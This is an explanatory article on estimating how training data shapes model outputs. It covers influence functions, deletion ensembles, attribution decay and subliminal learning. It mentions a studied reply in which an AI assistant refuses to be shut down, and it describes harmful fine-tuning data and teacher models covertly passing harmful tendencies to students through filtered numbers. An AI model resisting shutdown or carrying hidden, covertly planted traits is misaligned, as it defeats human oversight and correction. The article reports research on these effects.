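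"Collage" fairly describes what the patch formula produces, but it poorly describes how even a small network works. The formula needs the whole training set every time it runs, whereas the network has only its weights and no stored pictures to cut from. A filter built from averages also imitates the network about as well as the formula does. For large models, the word is misleading because it suggests that every output consists of identifiable pieces, which no one has shown. It also understates the cases in which a model reproduces a whole training image.

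## Calculated estimates of which training examples mattered

Large image generators and language models have no equivalent of the patch formula, so the only exact way to measure one example's effect is to retrain the model without it. Testing each of two million documents this way would take two million training runs, and many more to separate each result from chance. Researchers therefore estimate counterfactual influence from the already trained model. Their main tool is the influence function, which Frank Hampel introduced to statistics in 1974 and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to neural networks in 2017.

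### What happens when one example counts for less

Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on training example $i$ when the model has weights $\theta$, and let $L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)$ be the average over all $n$ examples. Suppose training finds the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimize $L$, so the gradient of $L$ at $\hat\theta$ is zero.

Now reduce the weight of example $k$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, so that the loss becomes $L(\theta) - \varepsilon\,\ell_k(\theta)$. Setting $\varepsilon = 1/n$ would remove the example completely. The minimum moves to some new point $\hat\theta(\varepsilon)$, where the new gradient is zero:

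$$\nabla L(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) - \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_k(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} - \nabla \ell_k(\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_k(\hat\theta).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of $L$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in every direction. Let $m$ be whatever the researcher wants to explain, such as the loss on one particular output. Removing example $k$ then changes $m$ by about

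$$\Delta m \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla m(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_k(\hat\theta).$$

The last factor, $\nabla \ell_k$, is the pull that example $k$ had on the weights. $H^{-1}$ converts that pull into a change in the weights, which is large where the loss is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply. $\nabla m$ converts the change in the weights into a change in $m$. If $m$ is a loss, a positive result means the model would have done worse on this output without the example.

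The mean of $n$ numbers is a good test because the exact answer is easy to work out. If each number $x_i$ has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x_i)^2$, the best $\theta$ is the mean $\bar x$ and the Hessian is 1. The formula estimates that removing $x_k$ shifts the mean by $(\bar x - x_k)/n$, while the true shift is $(\bar x - x_k)/(n-1)$. If ten numbers have a mean of 5 and we remove a 14, the other nine average 4, so the true shift is −1 and the estimate is −0.9. With a thousand numbers and the same mean, removing a 14 gives a true shift of −0.00901 and an estimate of −0.009. The estimate is more accurate, but the effect is about a hundred times smaller, which is a simple example of attribution decay.

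### What goes wrong in large networks

The derivation requires a gradient of zero, but developers usually stop training a large network before that point, while further training on the same data would still change the weights. The formula doesn't account for those changes. It describes how a nearby minimum would shift if the example were removed, which may differ from where the weights would have ended up after the same number of training steps without it.

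The formula also assumes that retraining would lead back to the same minimum, but a large network has many. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that removing even one example can change the step at which every other example appears, and that small differences early in training can send the weights to a different region. The formula cannot predict such a shift, even if the researcher fixes the random seed.

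Inverting the Hessian causes a different problem, because large networks have many directions in which the loss is flat, and inverting there means dividing by zero. A direction with a curvature of 0.001 multiplies the gradient by 1,000, so a small error in it can outweigh everything else, and a negative curvature reverses the sign. The usual remedy, damping, adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. With a constant of 0.01, the factor of 1,000 falls to 91. But Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, note that damping is equivalent to penalizing the model for moving away from its trained weights. The damped estimate therefore describes retraining with a penalty that real retraining does not have.

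Finally, the formula is a straight-line approximation, which works for small changes. To estimate the effect of removing a group of examples, such as an artist's whole portfolio, researchers add up the scores of its members. For the mean, this sum is 5 percent smaller than the true shift when 5 percent of the numbers are removed, and half the true shift when half of them are removed.

### Making the calculation affordable

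The Hessian of Gemma-2-2B would have about $7 \times 10^{18}$ entries, one for each pair of weights, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. The most common approximation for large models is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It ignores all interactions between layers and treats each layer separately. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) describes the steps for a layer with inputs $u$ and output gradients $\delta$:

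$$H_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[uu^{\top}], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^{\top}].$$

$A$ records how the layer's inputs vary together, and $S$ does the same for the gradients at its outputs. $A \otimes S$ is the table of every product of an entry in $A$ with an entry in $S$. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this table has a trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ have two million in total. EK-FAC uses $A$ and $S$ to find a set of directions in which the approximate curvature is simple, remeasures the curvature along each direction from the gradients of individual examples, and divides by it. Plain K-FAC skips the second measurement.

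Some methods simplify the calculation further to reduce computation. Gradient similarity drops the Hessian and compares only the two gradients. TRAK and TrackStar compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers and estimate the curvature from those lists.

The probability that a diffusion model will produce a given picture is hard to calculate, so *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues, 2025) uses substitutes, such as the denoising loss on the picture, averaged over random noise and noise levels. It also replaces the Hessian with a Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the denoiser as linear near its trained weights but keeps the curvature of the squared error. This matrix has no negative curvature, so a little damping is enough to make it invertible.

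They tested the scores with the linear datamodelling score, which most of the field relies on. They retrained the model on many random subsets of the data, added up the influence scores of the examples in each subset, and checked whether the sums ranked the retrained models correctly. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. Their method did better than earlier ones for diffusion models, both on this test and when they removed the top-ranked images and retrained. But even a perfect score would only show that the method predicts the stand-in, denoising loss, which can change for an image without much change in how often the model would generate it.

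### Treating the model as a random draw

Influence functions' predictions often had almost no correlation with the results when researchers removed single examples and retrained. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues argue that this is mostly due to noise between training runs. They treat a trained model as one draw from a distribution of possible models, which shifts slightly when an example is removed. If the shift were a hundredth of the standard deviation between runs, it would take about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it to reduce the standard error of the estimated shift to half the shift's size.

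In their own experiment, they made predictions by unrolled differentiation, a more computationally intensive method that tracks how reweighting an example would alter every training step. Predictions for individual runs had almost no correlation with the outcomes, but when they averaged over many random seeds, the predicted and actual means were clearly correlated. They also proved that the result of unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function if training runs long enough, with shrinking steps, and settles in a local minimum. The proof does not require a single optimum, but it leaves out a component along the flat directions. In a test on data about the strength of concrete, that component hardly affected the outputs.

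The team also used influence scores to choose 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images to delete before retraining an image classifier. Deleting images based on a single model's scores improved accuracy, and using scores averaged over ten models improved it more.

This defence relies on an average over training runs, which describes a training procedure. But a complaint is usually about one output from one released model, and in that case the correlation is still near zero.

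### Avoiding or correcting the Hessian

Kreer and colleagues get rid of the Hessian altogether. Their method adds small random disturbances to the trained weights many times and records the losses on the training example and on the output. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the example is influential:

$$\mathrm{BIF}(k, m) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_k(\theta),\, m(\theta)\big).$$

The minus sign appears because this version measures the effect of giving the example more weight, which lowers a loss that rises and falls with the example's own loss. The result is called a Bayesian influence function because the model's disturbed weights are samples from a probability distribution around the trained model.

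On small image classifiers retrained on subsets of CIFAR-10, the Bayesian method matched EK-FAC within the margin of error, although EK-FAC was about five times faster. On Pythia-14M, a very small language model, it did worse than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling weights for language models. On the largest models they timed, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for a small batch of queries, but they did not check those scores by retraining. Their 2026 conference slides give its current limits as a model size of about 3 billion parameters and a dataset of 50 million tokens.

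*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) keeps the Hessian and corrects the tendency to underestimate. The ordinary formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, but removing an example also removes its share of the curvature. The correction multiplies each score by $1/(1-h_k)$, where $h_k$ measures that share. For the mean of $n$ numbers, $h_k$ is $1/n$, and the correction turns the estimate $(\bar x - x_k)/n$ into the true change, $(\bar x - x_k)/(n-1)$. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested it by removing between 0.1 and 5 percent of the training data on five image, text and sound tasks. The corrected predictions were close to the true changes, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. All the models were logistic regressions, which have one optimum and train to convergence, so the correction has not been tested on the other problems of large networks.

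### Language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), the largest early study, applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the top-ranked training passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top-ranked passages included a science-fiction scene with a lonely ship's computer and a story about a man close to death in a desert. The influence was spread over many passages, which counts against the idea that such replies are copies of a few sources. A passage's influence also fell almost to zero when key phrases appeared in the opposite order.

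These rankings are suggestive, but Grosse and colleagues did not test them by retraining. They checked EK-FAC against a more local quantity, which measures how the model changes when it is kept close to its original weights and outputs, and acknowledged that influence functions for neural networks match real retraining poorly. They also searched only part of the training text and used only the MLP layers.

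A year later, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. The team fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones. The models then complied with about 90 percent of harmful requests, compared with less than 1 percent after training on harmless data alone, so the harmful examples were clearly responsible. Yet for Llama 2, the influence methods ranked a harmful example first in at most 7 percent of cases, slightly worse than picking at random. For Mistral, the best figure was 21 percent. Simply comparing the models' internal activations ranked a harmful example first at least 96 percent of the time.

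Li and colleagues blame errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the definition of influence in terms of changes to the weights, which can be large without changing behaviour much. However, they did not test EK-FAC, and the methods they did test matched arithmetic problems by type with 94 to 99 percent accuracy. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing a language model's training data.

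Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Under the Influence*. They trained one model on the full data and another without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the questions that the full model got right and the other got wrong, so the removed sentences must have made the difference. Then they counted how many of the ten top-ranked sentences came from the removed set. Their largest models trained on about 5 billion tokens.

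| What the model had learned | Example | Removed sentences in the top ten, best method |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
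| Facts, mixed public-domain text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | as above | 26% |

The scores in the table compare the influence on the right sentence with the influence on the wrong one. The method needed that comparison for reflexives and negatives, but it is rarely available for ordinary text. BM25, a standard keyword search, found reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on most of the other patterns.

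Many of the misses were still relevant. For a fact about Paris and France, a top-ranked sentence might mention only Paris. In the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the top-ranked sentences named just one of the two things the fact connected, and 19 percent named both. The top-ranked sentences were therefore usually related to the fact, but often weren't its source.

### The best evidence that the estimates work

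Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found a reason for some of the failures and a simple fix. They taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents contained each one. When they increased the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that EK-FAC recovered fell from 70 to 45 percent, and TRAK's fell from about 90 percent to below 10.

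The loss function causes part of the problem. Language models train on $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The gradient of this loss is $1-p$ times the gradient of the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, so it is only a hundredth as large when the model has learned a token well enough that $p = 0.99$. The words that state the fact therefore contribute almost nothing to the calculation once the model has learned them. Averaging over the whole document then hides this small contribution among those of irrelevant words.

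Yu and colleagues used log-odds to compute the gradients and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, these changes raised the recall of plain gradient comparison from 1 percent to 100 percent. Comparing internal activations worked poorly throughout these tests, so its strong results for Li and colleagues do not seem to generalize.

They then tested the repair on a separate fact-tracing dataset by deleting the top-ranked documents, retraining the model eight times, and measuring how much factual accuracy it lost. Deleting the documents chosen by EK-FAC reduced accuracy by 30 percent with the original scores and by 46 percent with both changes. For TRAK, log-odds alone increased the loss from 8 to 40 percent. This is the strongest evidence so far against the claim that influence functions do not work on language models, because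 removing the top-ranked documents made the model less accurate. The result applies to groups of documents and short factual answers, and a ranking that finds an important group can still be wrong about how much each document contributed.

When $m$ is a loss, swapping the training example and the output leaves the influence formula unchanged, so the calculation can start from the output instead. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They briefly trained one copy of a model to make its own output more likely and another to make it less likely, then looked for the training passages whose losses differed most between the two copies. On a small model trained on literary texts, removing the passages this method chose and retraining raised the loss on the output more than removing those chosen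 by three rival methods, though they tested this on only four outputs.

### Why outsiders can rarely do this

Influence functions avoid retraining but still require a lot of computation. Scoring every training example for one output means computing a gradient for each example, which takes about as much computation as one pass of training over the whole dataset. Saving the gradients for later queries is also impractical. For Gemma-2-2B, one uncompressed gradient at two bytes per weight takes up about 5 gigabytes, so a million would take up 5 petabytes. Grosse and colleagues shared each gradient among dozens of queries and narrowed the search with a keyword filter, which may miss influential passages with different wording. Sindlinger and colleagues needed 1,730 GPU-hours for their study, even though they scored only a sample of 5 million sentences and their models had at most a few hundred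 million parameters. Yu and colleagues spent about 2,400 GPU-hours on their main comparison.

A harder obstacle is that the calculation requires the model's weights and training data, and companies that sell access to a model usually provide neither. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested whether an outsider could train a substitute model and use its scores instead. For GPT-2, a small early language model, scores from GPT-2 itself achieved a linear datamodelling score of 0.169, and scores from DistilGPT2, a model two-thirds the size, achieved 0.165. The substitute needed a similar design, though. For ResNet-9, a small image classifier, using the same architecture gave 0.32, while using the differently built ResNet-18 gave only 0.10. Training the substitute to imitate the original model's outputs made little difference.

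A result of 0.17 is a weak relation even with full access. When the team calculated the scores from a version of GPT-2 that had not yet been fine-tuned on the data, the result was slightly better, at 0.18. That version could not have learned anything from the examples during fine-tuning, so the scores must at least partly measure how the examples relate to one another.

Substitute models also need the original training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of this data, but a summary is not enough to calculate gradients. Without the data, an outsider can at best test whether a particular work was in the training set, which does not show whether any output depended on it.

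## Experiments that remove or add training data

Researchers check estimates of influence by removing data, retraining the model and seeing what changes. Retraining takes so much computation that they have mostly removed only groups of images that some score had already picked out. In August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT published a way to remove every item in a training set, one at a time, without retraining. They found that almost no single item matters in large training sets. Other researchers have added data to finished models, and found that training on 10,000 lines of apparently meaningless numbers can change which animal a model names as its favourite.

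### Comparing two models picture by picture

A generated picture depends on the starting noise as well as the training data, so the comparison works only if two models trained on the same data turn the same noise into the same picture. Small image generators do this well, even when their designs differ. In *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023), Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues trained 100 diffusion models separately on CIFAR-10, and the models often produced indistinguishable pictures from the same noise. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports the same for different training procedures and different ways of running the denoising steps. Georgiev and colleagues also found that several versions of Stable Diffusion produced strongly similar pictures, but this is weaker evidence because the later versions continued the training of earlier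 ones.

Georgiev and colleagues then scored the training images with a version of TRAK, one of the gradient-based estimates. For each of 50 generated pictures, they removed the 200, 500 or 1,000 top-scoring images and retrained the model. They then resumed denoising from the half-finished picture, using the retrained model for some of the steps and the original model for the rest. Removing the top-scoring images changed the resulting pictures more than removing the same number of look-alike images did.

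Their scores also suggest that one image can help at one step and hurt at another, which a single score for the whole process can hide. For a generated red car on a grey background, a training photograph of a red car on grass had the highest score while the car's shape was forming. Later it had the lowest, possibly because its background did not match. When two of the 1,000 steps were at least 500 apart, their scores for the same picture were almost uncorrelated.

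Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, ran a larger retraining test on a latent diffusion model with 118,287 captioned training photographs. They had the model unlearn a generated picture, then ranked the training images by how much worse it had become at denoising them. For each of 110 pictures, they removed the top 500, 1,000 or 4,000 images and trained a new model from scratch, a total of 330 training runs per scoring method. The table gives the mean squared difference between the original picture and the retrained model's version from the same noise and prompt. D-TRAK is a variant of TRAK.

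| Images removed | Chosen at random | Chosen by unlearning | Chosen by D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (0.4%) | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.059 |
| 1,000 (0.8%) | 0.041 | 0.057 | 0.064 |
| 4,000 (3.4%) | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.078 |

Removing 4,000 random photographs changed the pictures no more than removing 500 did, so the random column mostly measures how much two training runs differ by chance. Removing a well-chosen 0.4 percent of the data made the difference 44 percent larger than that, and removing a well-chosen 3.4 percent nearly doubled it, so groups of images clearly matter. But this test would not detect an effect much smaller than the chance difference, and the effect of one photograph is almost certainly that small.

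### Deleting an item by switching off part of the model

Dai and Gifford avoid retraining by building an ensemble of separate diffusion models, each trained independently on its own portion of the data. At every denoising step, each model predicts the clean picture, and the ensemble uses the average. To delete a training image, they switch off every model that was trained on it and average the rest. This removes the image's influence completely because the remaining models were never trained on it.

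The difficulty is deleting one image without deleting others too. Suppose an ensemble has four components, A, B, C and D, and each image is used to train exactly two of them. There are six possible pairs, so up to six images can each have a different pair. Switching off A and B deletes the image assigned to that pair. Every other image's pair includes C or D, so at least one remaining component has trained on it.

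The number of possible pairings grows very fast. With 22 components and every image in 11 of them, there are

$$\binom{22}{11} = 705{,}432$$

different assignments. Twenty-two training runs can therefore do the work of several hundred thousand. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford's earlier paper on the method, used ensembles of 22 or 24 components, each trained on about half the data.

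For a generated picture $y$, let $y_{-i}$ be the picture that the ensemble produces from the same noise and prompt after deleting item $i$. The counterfactual radius is the largest change that any single deletion can cause:

$$\mathrm{CR}(y) = \max_i \; d(y, y_{-i}).$$

The distance $d$ can compare pixels or the outputs of an image-recognition network, which are closer to what the pictures show. A radius of zero means that the model would have made exactly the same picture no matter which single training item was left out. Dai and Gifford call such a picture unattributable.

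The deletion is exact, but the radius measures slightly more than the deleted item's influence. Switching off 11 of 22 components also changes the average and reduces the weight of some remaining images more than others. This makes a small radius more convincing, because the picture changed little even with half the model removed along with the item. A large radius is harder to interpret because, in a small training set, some of it may come from disagreement between components trained on different halves of the data.

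### Attribution decay

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles, each on between 256 and 162,770 images, drawn from seven public collections of digits, clothes, small photographs, celebrity faces and artworks. They generated 25 to 100 pictures with each ensemble and calculated the radius of each picture. The average radius fell as the training set grew, a trend they call attribution decay. It followed an inverse power law, in which every tenfold increase in data divides the radius by the same factor. The law accounts for 85 percent of the variation between ensembles when the distance compares pixels, and 59 percent when it compares content. The trend is more striking because the radius is a maximum, and a larger training set offers more deletions that could cause a big change.

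They tested several other explanations:

- **The ensemble design.** They trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on handwritten digits: one on 256 images, one on 1,024, and one for every possible removal of a single image from either set. The radius was again smaller for the larger set.
- **The share of data removed.** One image is a smaller fraction of a larger set. They therefore split the digits at random into 96 groups and deleted one group at a time, always about 1 percent of the data. The radius still fell between 256 and 8,192 images, even though a deletion took away about three images in the first case and 85 in the second.
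- **Repetition.** Most of the ensembles trained for a similar number of steps, so images in the small sets came up more often. Two ensembles that went through 10,627 and 162,770 faces the same number of times also showed the decay.
- **Prompts.** The decay also appeared in ensembles that follow text prompts, trained on 712 to 162,770 faces.

*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* looked for generated pictures with a radius of exactly zero by training an ensemble on digits whose pixels were all either black or white. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 did not change in any pixel under any deletion. Each deletion removed one of 190 random groups of about 316 training images, though it switched off only about a tenth of the ensemble.

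Decay makes resemblance a poor guide to influence. Dai and Gifford matched each generated picture to the most similar training image, deleted that image and generated the picture again. If the new picture still matched the deleted image best, then the resemblance could not have been due to that image. They corrected for chance by deleting unrelated images too:

$$\text{false attribution rate} \approx \frac{P(\text{match unchanged after deleting the matched item})}{P(\text{match unchanged after deleting an unrelated item})}.$$

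If the match survives in 72 of 100 cases in the first test and 90 of 100 in the second, about 80 percent of the matches are false. The share of false matches rose with the size of the training set. One picture from an ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks most resembled *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and deleting Campin's work changed the picture considerably. A picture from an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks most resembled a view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones, but deleting everything by Jones barely changed it.

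### When every item is dispensable but the group is not

Dai and Gifford deleted one item at a time, which can miss a set of items that is essential even though each member is dispensable. Suppose a model needs to train on at least one of two near-identical photographs to generate a certain picture. Deleting either photograph alone changes nothing, so the counterfactual radius is zero and the picture counts as unattributable, even though deleting both would prevent the model from generating it.

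Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is a familiar problem for the idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause. Dai and Gifford cite David Lewis's 1973 paper on causation for their version of that idea. Other measures of influence divide the credit differently. In the table, 1 means that whether the model generates the picture depends entirely on the data.

| Measure | Each of 2 copies | Each of 10 copies |
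|---|---|---|
| Delete one copy, keep everything else | 0 | 0 |
| Average over models trained on random quarters of the data | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Delete all the copies together | 1 | 1 |

The second row gives the definition that Zhang and colleagues used for language models. With two copies, three quarters of the models trained without the first copy also lack the second, so the first gets a score of 0.75. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the average change each copy makes when the copies are added in random order. Only the copy added first makes any difference, so the copies get equal shares.

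Dai and Gifford partly address the problem by deleting larger units. A unit was every photograph of one person in six ensembles and every work by one artist in two. For both kinds of unit, the radius was smaller for the larger training sets. Deleting every photograph of a person removes near-identical photographs of that person together. But it does not help when similar images belong to different units, such as reproductions of a painting by different photographers, or landscapes by painters who worked in the same style. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, a commentary for the image-licensing trade, also points out that deleting one file of a famous painting leaves reproductions and crops of it elsewhere in the data.

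The deleted units were also small. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* lists 2,108 artists for the collection of 50,000 artworks, or about 24 works each, so deleting a typical artist removed 0.05 percent of the data. A typical person in the largest set of faces accounted for 0.01 percent. The two artist ensembles differed in more than training set size, because they used different collections, one containing only faces from museum artworks. The evidence for single images and people is firmer because it includes sets of different sizes from the same collection.

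The results from the 96 random groups are also inconclusive, although each group contained about 1 percent of the data. A random split spreads every kind of digit across all the groups, so deleting one group leaves plenty of similar digits in the others. Wang and colleagues did see an effect after removing less than half as much data, which they chose for its influence on one picture. Removing larger groups of images with something in common has a more obvious effect. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford removed all images of one kind of digit or garment, either by switching off model components or by retraining. With both methods, the models generally produced that kind less often.

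Dai and Gifford accept this limit. They write that their findings do not rule out attribution to larger groups, and that attributing a picture to the training set as a whole is always correct. How large a group has to be is still an open question. *GUDA* (2026) estimates the influence of a whole style or category of object with less computation, by briefly adjusting the trained model instead of retraining it without the group.

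They conjecture that decay happens because the features a model relies on are repeated across its training data. If so, removing duplicates before training should make outputs easier to attribute, even though it makes the model copy less. In the two-photograph example, deleting one copy in advance would raise the radius from zero to its maximum. They have not yet tested this prediction.

### From ensembles to ordinary models, and from pictures to text

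No commercial image generator is known to use the ensemble design, and Stable Diffusion has no separate part that was trained on a given artist and could be switched off. However, the ensembles behave much like ordinary models. Dai and Gifford trained 24 single models on the same datasets as the ensembles and found that picture quality, by the usual measure, rarely differed between the two by much more than a factor of two. The ensembles did worse on small datasets, where their pictures were blurry, and better on large ones.

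*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* also compares switching off components with retraining on a set of 384 images. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, Dai and Gifford listed the eight images whose removal changed it most and the eight it most resembled. The two lists had an image in common 272 times when they switched off components and 283 times when they retrained, compared with 159 expected by chance. The two methods thus give similar estimates of how often the most influential images are also among the most similar, but they may still identify different influential images for a particular picture.

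The art ensembles and some of the face ensembles in that earlier paper used Stable Diffusion's pretrained compressor, whose vast training set may have included the same pictures. Switching off components does not remove what the compressor learned, so the deletion may be incomplete. For the other face ensembles, Dai and Gifford trained their own compressor on separate photographs.

The bigger uncertainty is whether these results hold for much larger training sets. The largest set tested had 162,770 images, while commercial generators train on up to about a billion. The trend suggests that single images matter even less at that scale, but this extrapolates over a factor of about 6,000. The trend also describes averages, so it does not rule out an occasional near-copy of a training image.

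*When AI art has no author* (2026), MIT's account of the research, calls it an open question whether influence also shrinks in text models as the training set grows. Dai and Gifford expect this decay in other kinds of model too, because redundancy is a property of the data. Zhang and colleagues' results for small language models fit that expectation, but the team did not test for the decay itself.

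Text is also harder to compare because a tiny change in a language model's probabilities can change one word, and every later word depends on that word. Two models may therefore write quite different continuations even if the deleted document hardly mattered. Researchers can instead compare the probabilities that the models give to a fixed text, but this is slightly different from testing whether the model would have written it.

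### Adding data: subliminal learning

Adding data to a finished model takes much less computation than removing it, since the researcher only has to continue the training. One surprising result of adding data is what Alex Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment. Cloud's team gave a teacher model an instruction such as "You love owls" and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a student, a second copy of the same starting model, on the remaining numbers. Students trained on numbers from the owl teacher named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student through numbers, even after the researchers filtered out numbers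 with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether training on ordinary sentences can also pass on a preference. Their teacher, a copy of OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 nano with a favourite animal, paraphrased 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals. A second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases. To control for the effects of paraphrasing itself, they trained other copies on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite animal. The preference for dolphins was 19 points higher than in the control, and the preference for eagles was 11 points higher. Preferences for elephants and wolves were 2 to 3 points higher, and the result for owls could have been chance.

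In a second test, the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults, such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies. Its students still came to like dolphins, by 18 points more than the control. Students trained on the control teacher's versions of the same insults showed no significant change, so reading about dolphins did not by itself cause the preference. The teacher's preference had an effect that the content of the sentences cannot explain, although nobody checked the paraphrases systematically by hand, so some subtle difference in meaning may remain.

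How reliably a trait transfers from teacher to student varies widely. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in eight more kinds of training task. When the task was summarizing texts, a preference for whales transferred in nearly 100 percent of cases and a preference for giraffes in none. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can also pick up a trait similar to its teacher's, sometimes more strongly than it picks up the teacher's own trait, so testing only for the original trait can miss the effect.

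### What the student learns, and why the starting model matters

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) traces most of the effect to one direction in the model's activations. The researchers found this direction by averaging the teacher's activations under the animal instruction and subtracting their average under a neutral instruction. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model behave much as if it had received the instruction. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations similarly. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher's activations while it generated the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the shift in a fine-tuned student removed more than half of its new preference.

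A simplified calculation shows how numbers can carry a preference for owls. Let $h$ be an activation, $v$ the shift that the instruction causes in the teacher, and $U$ a matrix that turns activations into scores for the next digit. The student starts without the shift and learns one of its own, $b$, by matching the teacher's scores:

$$L(b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert U(h+v) - U(h+b)\rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert U(v-b)\rVert^2.$$

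The first step of gradient descent from $b = 0$ goes in the direction $U^{\top}Uv$. Its overlap with the owl direction is

$$v^{\top}U^{\top}Uv = \lVert Uv\rVert^2,$$

which is positive whenever the shift affects the digits at all. The student moves towards loving owls because, in this model, that is one way of getting the digits right.

If the student starts from a different model, with its own matrix $U'$ and its own owl direction $v'$, the overlap becomes $(U'v')\cdot(Uv)$. This can be positive, negative or zero, because a love of owls need not affect the digits in the same way in both models. Real networks are not linear, and students usually train on the digits the teacher wrote rather than on its scores, but Blank and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. Directions from the model Qwen helped Qwen predict its own number sequences, while directions from another model, OLMo,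 made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's sequences.

Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a later finding that training on ordinary language can pass a trait between different models where training on numbers had failed. Gisler and colleagues say that in one such experiment the filtering had missed words associated with the trait, so the student may have learned it from the content.

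Even with a shared starting model the effect can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, point to the training method. LoRA, a cheap and popular way of fine-tuning, leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to each weight matrix:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$ limits how complicated the correction can be, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, a rank of 8 means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found it only with low-rank training.

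Whether the student picked up the teacher's preference also depended on the surrounding text. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a standing instruction that called the student ChatGPT. When the test used the same instruction, 98 percent of the student's answers about favourite animals mentioned wolves, compared with 9 percent before training. When the instruction called it Qwen instead, only 1 percent did.

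These results make subliminal learning look less general, but it is still a risk because many companies fine-tune with LoRA and many conversations begin with the same standard instruction. It is also unclear how well the explanation accounts for the strong results with OpenAI's models, since OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

### How a small dataset can matter when its items do not

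Fine-tuning a language model on ten thousand number sequences can change its behaviour markedly, even though its original training data contained trillions of words. This is partly because fine-tuning comes last, so no later data dilute its effect, and because the student may go through the same examples many times. Gisler and colleagues, for example, used each paraphrase ten times.

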